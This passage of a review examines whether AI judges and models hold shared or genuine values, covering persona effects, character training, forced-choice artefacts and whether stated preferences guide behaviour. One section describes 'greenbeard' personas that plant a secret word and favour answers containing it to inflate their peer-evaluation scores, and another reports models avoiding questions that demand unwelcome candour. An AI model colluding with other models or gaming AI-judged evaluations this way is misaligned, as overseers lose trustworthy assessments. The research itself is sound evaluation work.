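This might suggest that the two companies' principles ask for much the same behaviour. Alternatively, Claude 4 Sonnet may have been the strongest of the four models and written answers that did well on nearly any list of good qualities. Claude 3.5 Haiku came last on both lists, so Anthropic's training alone doesn't explain the result. With only four models, one of them OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 Nano, we can't tell which explanation is right.

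### Persona and underlying model

The results so far come from models without a special persona. Chang and colleagues also gave each of five models five prompts. One prompt was neutral, and the other four described a utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic or corporate assistant. All 25 combinations of model and prompt answered questions and judged one another on kindness. The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores, and the underlying model for 21%.

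Suppose model X scores 6 with an empathetic persona and 2 with a corporate one, while model Y scores 8 and 4. The four scores have a mean of 5 and a variance of 5. The models' averages are 4 and 6, which have a variance of 1, so the model's share of the variance is 1/5, or 20%. The calculation assigns the other 80% to the persona.

This method attributes all the variance to the persona except the part due to the difference between the models' averages. Suppose X instead scores 7 and 1, and Y scores 3 and 9. The persona's share would be 90%, even though both personas have the same average score of 5, because the two models react to the personas in opposite ways. Part of the 79% could arise the same way.

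Chang and colleagues take the 21% as evidence that models have tendencies that persist across prompts. That seems right, but the figure depends on what they chose to vary. An empathetic persona is almost certain to affect a test of kindness, and with four less relevant personas, the underlying model might have accounted for a much larger share.

*Side Effects of Character Training* (2026) applied EigenBench to versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained to have different characters. A strong model first wrote answers in the intended character, and Qwen learned to prefer these to its own. Qwen then trained on its own reflections and conversations in that character. In a test that combined three trained characters with three prompts, training accounted for 78.5% of the variance in scores and the prompt for 21.5%.

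These figures almost reverse EigenBench's, but they don't conflict, because the five models in EigenBench were all general-purpose assistants and had less room to differ than Qwen models trained to be loving, sarcastic or deliberately harmful. The share of variance due to training also depended on the trait. It was 95.2% in scores for being loving, but only 42.6% in scores for "misalignment", the name of the harmful character.

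This experiment is also a good test of the method, because the researchers knew which character each model had learned. Across 11 characters, training raised a model's score for the intended character by an average of 156 Elo points, which corresponds to about 2.5 times as much trust as the original model received. The judges had evidently detected something real about the models' behaviour.

However, the sarcastic model scored 140 points above the original for misalignment, more than the model trained to be misaligned, which scored 115 points above it. The paper concludes that training for sarcasm has a harmful side effect. The judges could also have mistaken sarcasm for malice in some cases, and human readers could help settle whether they did.

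Prompts can also have unexpected effects. When researchers told the original model to act misaligned, it refused, and its score for goodness rose because the judges rated the refusal favourably.

### Personas that reward a secret word

A group of models could cheat in this kind of evaluation by putting a signal in their answers and voting for any answer that contains it. Biologists call a similar idea the greenbeard effect, after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers green beards and makes them help anyone else who has one.

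Chang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 Mini. They began with three ordinary personas and added up to five identical "greenbeards", prompted to use the word "plebeian" and to prefer answers containing it. The greenbeards' scores rose rapidly as more were added.

The reason is that each new greenbeard is both another judge that favours the group and another answer for the group to favour. Suppose every ordinary judge trusts all the models equally, while greenbeard judges trust each greenbeard three times as much as each ordinary model. With three ordinary models, the scores work out as follows:

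| Greenbeards | Score of each greenbeard | Score of each ordinary model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.222 | 0.111 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.158 | 0.070 | 2.25 |

The ratio would approach 3 as more greenbeards joined. EigenTrust strengthens the effect because the greenbeards' higher scores also give their votes more weight.

Chang and colleagues report that the original three personas' scores hardly changed, even when greenbeards were the majority. But they adjusted the scores so that the average of the three personas' scores was always the same, so the result shows only that the personas kept their positions relative to one another. The greenbeards also didn't always follow their instructions, and Chang and colleagues expect that a more forceful prompt would let the greenbeards dominate the ranking.

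Real models could produce a weaker version of this effect without any plan to cheat. If models from one family use similar phrases and favour familiar wording, those phrases work much like the secret word, and each added family member could raise the others' scores. The earlier version of the paper has a little evidence on this. Adding Claude 3.5 Haiku to a group raised Claude 4 Sonnet's kindness score from 1530 to 1543, but adding Sonnet lowered Haiku's from 1427 to 1420. Mutual favouritism should have raised both scores, so Haiku may simply have judged Sonnet's answers to be kind.

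### Why one dimension can fit most verdicts

The vectors in EigenBench can have any number of dimensions. With one dimension, each author has a number for its kindness, and each judge has a number for how strongly it responds to kindness. If the judges' numbers are positive, the judges all rank the authors in the same order and differ only in how decisive they are.

In the earlier version of the paper, one dimension fitted the verdicts almost as well as 30 for the 25 combinations of model and persona. There are reasons to expect this even without a common set of values.

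The main reason agreement between judges may not show shared preferences is that every judge received the same constitution. Two judges can agree about which answer better fits deep ecology even if neither would defend deep ecology in its own answers.

The differences between the answers may also have been too obvious to reveal much about the judges. If an empathetic persona comforts someone and a corporate persona recommends a meeting, nearly any reading of the kindness criteria leads to the same choice. The judges could still disagree when choosing between two caring answers, one gentle and one blunt. Shared habits, such as preferring a certain tone, would also fit into a single dimension.

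Even real agreement about kindness would show little about how models weigh kindness against other values, because EigenBench uses one constitution at a time. Two models could rank answers identically for kindness and for honesty but make opposite choices when a kind answer would have to be dishonest. Other methods study such conflicts by forcing the model itself to choose.

The final version of the paper also shows that one dimension isn't always enough. When 37 models judged one another on kindness, the fit kept improving up to about 30 dimensions, including on verdicts held back from the fitting. A large and varied group of judges therefore seems to interpret the same criteria in many slightly different ways.

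A persona can change how a model interprets a trait such as kindness. Chang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the personas of 20 historical figures, which then judged one another on kindness. They rated Martin Luther King's persona the kindest and those of Lenin and Nietzsche the least kind. But the vectors representing the judges also ranged from secular figures, such as the physicist Richard Feynman, to religious ones, such as Pope Francis. Part of what looks like a model's standard of kindness may therefore come from its persona.

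### Judges with different characters

A prompt gives a judge a character temporarily, but developers also train characters into their models. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (November 2026), Garg had judges with different trained characters score the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, and differences in story quality can't explain this because the stories were identical.

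A change in a judge's scores doesn't necessarily mean its preferences have changed. A character that only made the judge more lenient would raise its scores but leave its ranking of the stories the same.

Judges from different developers may also agree because they were trained to have similar characters, since most commercial assistants learn to be polite and helpful. Such agreement would be closer to a shared preference than agreement on a mathematics answer is, but it would concern how the judges score stories, not how they behave.

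Garg also found that judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or family. The greenbeards show how much strong favouritism could damage a peer ranking, but Garg's result suggests that a shared character doesn't normally produce favouritism that strong, at least when models judge fiction.

Garg ran the experiment out of concern about using models to supervise other models. Garg cites research from 2024 in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data did. A closely related model might therefore be the best supervisor, but it could also share the values and blind spots of the model it supervises. In Garg's experiment, judges from the same family as the author recognised its character no better than other judges did, so they had no special insight of this kind to offset their slight favouritism.

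Stories may be a weak test of favouritism, though, because an author's character doesn't always show in its fiction. A cautious model and a reckless one could write much the same detective story, but they would probably give different advice on whether to leave a job. Researchers could have Garg's judges score answers to questions like that, with each character as both judge and author. If judges favoured their own kind, they would show extra trust in other models with the same character, as well as any extra trust they had in themselves.

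## Do a model's choices as a judge show what it values itself?

If a judge regularly picks the kinder of two answers, it is tempting to conclude that it values kindness. That conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The judge still picks the kinder answer when the wording and format of the question change.
2. It applies a standard of its own, and isn't predicting what a human rater or the author of the rubric would pick.
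3. The same standard guides what it writes and does when it isn't judging.

Most of the research tests whether a model's choices are stable. Choices must be stable to show what the model itself values, but stability isn't enough. A student who has learned exactly what a strict examiner wants would also give stable answers, even without agreeing with them.

### The case for reading choices as values

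*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that models' choices reveal their values. The researchers listed 500 possible events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid impact, and asked 23 models which event in a pair they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". Each pair appeared in both orders, usually with ten repeats of each prompt. This is pairwise judging without a rubric, so agreement between models can't come from shared instructions about what counts as better.

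The researchers then looked for a set of utilities that would explain each model's choices. A utility is a number for how strongly the model favours an event. In their statistical model, the utility of event x varies around an average μₓ with variance σₓ², and the chance that the model prefers x to y is

P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, P is Φ(1), or 0.84.

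They measured coherence partly by counting cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Three pairwise choices can turn out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. The largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. The fitted utilities also predicted choices left out of the fitting better for larger models than for smaller ones.

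More capable models also had more similar utilities, perhaps because they were trained on overlapping texts. If these utilities are values, the similarity is direct evidence that models share them.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models' utilities were stable by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, relabelling the options and rephrasing the request. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This goes beyond choosing between A and B, but the model still only had to say which painting it would save.

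Their most disturbing result was that GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate such exchange rates, they fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives. If two countries have the same slope a, and b is higher by d for the second country, then one life there is worth e^(d/a) lives in the first. With a slope of 1, a tenfold exchange rate needs a utility gap of 2.3. With a slope of 0.2, a gap of 0.46 is enough. A model that responds weakly to the number of lives can therefore have an extreme exchange rate even if it only slightly favours one country.

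In 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* used the same approach. This website ranks people, companies and countries by the choices of recent models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The questions include "Who do you care about more?" and which of two countries the model trusts more to be a force for good. Each model gives a brief reason and then picks A or B, once with the options in each order. The Center for AI Safety presents the results as each model's own preferences and values.

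Its method leaves out replies in which a model refuses to choose. If a model refused to choose between people in 90 of 100 comparisons, the method would still produce a ranking from the other ten. Every prompt also begins by telling the model it is a helpful assistant, so the choices may show how the model thinks a helpful assistant should answer.

### How indifference can look like a preference

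A forced choice between A and B gives a model no way to indicate that it has no preference. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that this explained GPT-4o's apparent ranking of human lives. They repeated the comparison for the same 11 countries with two rating scales. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

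A forced choice could create the ranking. In an invented example, three models must choose between saving ten people in Brazil and ten in Japan. Two of them are indifferent but break ties by different rules.

| How the model chooses | Brazil shown first | Japan shown first | Brazil's win rate | With a neutral option | With one more life in Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, picks the first option | Brazil | Japan | 50% | Neutral | Japan |
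| Indifferent, picks the name earlier in the alphabet | Brazil | Brazil | 100% | Neutral | Japan |
| Strongly prefers saving Brazilians | Brazil | Brazil | 100% | Brazil | Brazil |

Averaging over both orders of the options shows that the model that picks the first option is indifferent, but the model that picks alphabetically still looks the same as one with a strong preference. With 11 countries, the alphabetical rule would produce a ranking with no cycles, and the fitted utilities would predict every held-out choice. Coherence therefore can't show that a forced choice reflects a preference.

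Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It consistently took the money when the amount rose to $10,000, and the car when the amount fell to $1,000. They argue that picking "A" in both orders is how the model expresses indifference, and that averaging over the orders turns this into a 50% win rate. This is convincing for ties that a model breaks by position, but averaging doesn't correct for ties that it breaks by a feature of the options, such as a familiar name.

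Khan's result has another explanation. Developers train chat models to treat people equally, so "No preference" may be a learned answer that hides a difference in how the model chooses. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly.

Adding a life to one side, as in the last column of the table, would help show whether a model is indifferent, because an indifferent model should switch to whichever side saves more people. If GPT-4o repeatedly chose one Japanese life over several American ones, a tie-breaking rule couldn't explain those choices. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings for each country and didn't calculate exchange rates, so their experiment doesn't directly test the ten-to-one figure.

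They also found that other format changes affected models' answers. In one test of five models on opinion-survey questions, reversing the order of the response options, or asking for a number instead of the full text, often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human survey. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) cites similar work by Röttger and colleagues, in which models gave substantively different answers about values when they no longer had to pick from a list.

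### Better options that lose

Another way to test a preference is to improve the option the model chose. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer a better version of A to B. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 events from Mazeika's list and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. One of these seven-step ladders describes a person's happiness over ten minutes, from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense joy of their life.

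When models compared two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. They then compared each step with 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving an alligator's life. A model should choose a better step over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a worse step. On average, models did this across all seven steps in only 59.5% of cases.

In an example from the online summary of *Incoherent Values?*, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose human happiness over the alligator less often when the amount of happiness rose from the third step to the fourth, and again from the sixth to the seventh. The model prefers more happiness to less when it compares the two directly, so such a drop can create a cycle in its preferences.

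The ladder test is harder than the test that gave Mazeika's cycle rate of under 1%, which may explain these failures. Random sets of three events often include easy choices, such as one between a kayak and an asteroid impact, while neighbouring steps of a ladder are close together. A single drop also fails the whole ladder. If each of the six moves up a ladder independently had an 8% chance of a drop, about 61% of the ladders would pass (0.92⁶). The models' choices mostly moved in the right direction, with occasional reversals.

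The table shows how often all seven steps were in order for models tested with reasoning switched off and on.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than size. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both settings, but reasoning made GLM-4.5 Hybrid worse.

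However, a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has consistent values. A model that always chose the alligator, no matter how happy the person became, would pass because its choices never moved in the wrong direction. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score with reasoning on, but its choices changed unusually little from step to step, so its lead may partly reflect insensitivity to the improvements. Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders, though people reviewed them and GPT-5.5 checked their order.

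### The same choice in a news article or a video script

A model's values should also stay the same when the task changes. For *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models. In one condition, the models simply chose between two options. In the others, they made the choice while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a personal video.

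Changing the task affected the models' choices much more than rewording the question did. Exchange rates between outcomes, such as lives in one region against lives in another, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. The finer rankings were less dependable, but the broad order of the categories stayed the same, so a model that ranked saving lives far above receiving small gifts would probably do so in any of these tasks.

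When comparing countries, all five models were more favourable to poorer countries in video scripts, and to richer ones when they had no writing task, relative to their own averages. This agreement between models concerns what suits a particular kind of text. The stability checks in *Utility Engineering* didn't test whether the kind of text affects a model's choices, because the longest added context was unrelated programming material, which gave the model no reason to answer differently.

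A model might adapt its answers to different audiences without changing its values, as people do when they write for a newspaper or a personal video. But its choices would then show what it expects each audience to want, rather than what it would choose for itself.

### Whose preference is it?

A model can produce coherent preferences while playing someone else. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B make the same kind of choices in the role of various American politicians. The utilities it produced as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. One model can't hold all these values, so a coherent set of utilities doesn't show whether the model itself holds the values it expresses.

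The values a model expresses when nobody has given it a character are its own only if the preferences it states also guide how it behaves. Without an assigned character, the model still plays the ordinary assistant, a character developers have trained it to play. If the assistant's stated preferences do guide its behavior, it matters less that the character came from training, since people acquire many of their values from others too.

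Judges in particular may be predicting human choices rather than expressing their own preferences, because their instructions usually ask which answer is more helpful or accurate, and developers often measure their success by how well they match human raters. Suppose two judges each predict the human choice correctly 85% of the time and make independent mistakes. Like the shared habit of picking tidier answers, this can produce a respectable kappa (0.49 in this case) even if neither judge has a preference of its own.

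*Can LLMs Coordinate?* describes an experiment in which the models' only goal was to match each other's answers. A Schelling point is an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it too, such as meeting under the clock at a railway station. The experimenter gave 75 short prompts, such as "A capital in Europe", to five models (GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) and told them that they would earn a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer.

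All five models answered "7" when asked for a number between 1 and 10, and "pond" when given "A minor lake". Four answered "Springfield" to "A minor town in the USA". GPT-5 did best, averaging 1.84 matches out of a possible four. Across all the prompts, two models gave the same answer about 43% of the time.

Models can agree because they are predicting one another's answers. Here they were trying to guess what the others would say, so their agreement on ponds isn't good evidence that they especially like ponds. In its written reasoning, Claude mentions looking for a "schelling point answer", although the instructions didn't use that term.

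The experiment can't show how much of the agreement came from prediction. Readers pointed out that the models might give many of the same answers without an incentive to match, because they learned common associations from similar texts. The experimenter agreed that asking for short answers without mentioning the game would be a useful baseline. For example, if two models matched on 35% of prompts without the game and 43% with it, trying to match would account for only eight percentage points.

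Researchers could run a similar comparison on judges by asking the same model, in separate prompts, which answer it would choose, which one most people would choose and which one other models would choose. If all three choices always matched, the model's own choice would add no information beyond its predictions. If its own choice consistently differed from its predictions, the difference would more plausibly reflect a preference of its own.

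### Do models write what they prefer as judges?

In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu and colleagues found that models that agreed with GPT-4o as judges usually also wrote answers that GPT-4o liked. This result compares how models rank on the two measures, and the rankings can match even if no single model writes the kind of answer it prefers as a judge.

For example, suppose Anna is better than Ben both at writing essays and at marking them, so ranking them by either skill gives the same order. Anna could still give her highest marks to plain essays while writing ornate ones herself.

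Liu and colleagues also make this distinction, and cite earlier work in which a model rejected its own answer to a mathematics problem or preferred a different option from the one it had chosen. They warn that training a model as a judge could raise its score on their test without making its answers much better. If a developer can improve a model's verdicts separately from its writing, the verdicts do not reliably predict what it will write.

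A gap between what a model prefers as a judge and what it writes, like the one in Claude Sonnet 4.5, may only reflect its writing ability. Someone can love good violin playing and still play badly, so the gap doesn't prove that the model lacks the preference.

Researchers would learn more by studying features that every model can easily produce, such as admitting uncertainty or keeping an answer short. They could measure how strongly a judge favours each feature between otherwise identical answers, then how often the same model includes it without being asked. If the judge strongly favoured short answers but usually wrote long ones, lack of ability would be unlikely to explain the difference.

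### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether stated preferences motivate models. They measured seven models' utilities for outcomes such as policies or lives saved in different countries, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won a competition. The model had ranked this outcome highly in one version of the prompt and near the bottom in the other.

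Judges that didn't know about the promised outcomes preferred the text written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is hardly different from chance. When explicitly urged to make an effort, the models produced the preferred text 76.8% of the time, so they were capable of better work.

This may have happened because the models did not believe in the sponsor, or because they had learned to do equally good work whatever the reward. Human professionals often do the same. A doctor who prefers one patient's politics to another's should still treat both well, and an assistant that is similarly even-handed might be acting on a value of its own.

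The promised outcome did matter when it was harmful. Texts written to win funding for a harmful cause beat texts written without a sponsor only 40.5% of the time, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. So models can change their work in response to its consequences, but the fine distinctions in their utility rankings didn't lead them to do so. Zhou and Ackerman also cite research by Slama and colleagues in which preferences predicted models' refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

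Stated preferences also failed to predict choices in games. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models showed less concern for other players and the environment when they played than their answers had suggested, and they favoured their own payoff more than the researchers had predicted from those answers. The games were short and the other players followed a script, so the gap might differ in longer interactions with real people.

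*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten models with 47 people and found that, in both groups, declared values only weakly matched choices in specific situations. Since people also have this gap between words and actions, it doesn't show that models have no values. But it does mean that agreement on declared values is poor evidence of similar behavior.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Some experiments measure what models do instead of relying on the preferences they state. Tim, a researcher who posted interim results on the discussion site LessWrong, based one set of rankings on answers to nearly 44,000 requests that each set two values against each other. In one request, a volunteer asked for help recovering deleted evidence from a suspected child predator's computer.

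The resulting rankings correctly predicted 88.1% of held-out comparisons between values for Grok 4, but only 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini. In longer conversations with four models, the rankings predicted better than chance which of two values a model would show more strongly. Rewriting borderline requests to appeal to a model's highest-ranked values didn't reduce refusals overall, so some trained rules seem to override these preferences.

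Claude's and Grok's value rankings were negatively correlated, whereas Mazeika found that capable models' utilities converge. But two models could both prefer a fall in global poverty to an asteroid impact and still respond very differently when two reasonable values conflict in a user's request.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models by having them choose between two questions and answer the one they picked, or choose between two realistic work assignments and begin one. In another test, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. When tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output, the models were more likely to choose the shorter version for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors.

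The models had similar preferences among ten types of question, with a median rank correlation of about 0.79 between pairs. Nearly all preferred questions that invited the kind of reflective writing they produced when free to write anything. They generally avoided requests for ethical judgments and product recommendations.

This correlation could come mostly from agreement about the top and bottom of the rankings. If two models put the same type first and the same two types last, but ordered the other seven at random, their rankings would have an average correlation of 0.66. The models seem to share some likes and dislikes, though they may agree less about ordinary questions.

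The models also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. By one estimate, a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. A model may reward candour when it judges by a rubric but avoid situations that require candour from it. Avoiding these questions doesn't show that the model would answer them dishonestly if it had to.

These choices are better evidence of preferences than just answering A or B, because the model has to follow through. But nobody knows whether sorting a long list of words is any burden to a model. A model may also choose what it does well, or what developers have trained it to find appropriate. Wang and colleagues argue that training goals don't easily explain the dislike of tedious work, since users often want models to do it. They couldn't check this because they had no access to versions of the models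 from before their final training.

Models agreed less when the tasks became more like real work. For the work assignments, the correlations between models were around 0.5 to 0.6, and some pairs showed almost no agreement. The models' free-time choices also diverged once they had tools. When they were asked only to write whatever they liked, they mostly produced contemplative essays, often about memory or attention. When Wang and colleagues also gave them web access and a computer to run commands on, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.
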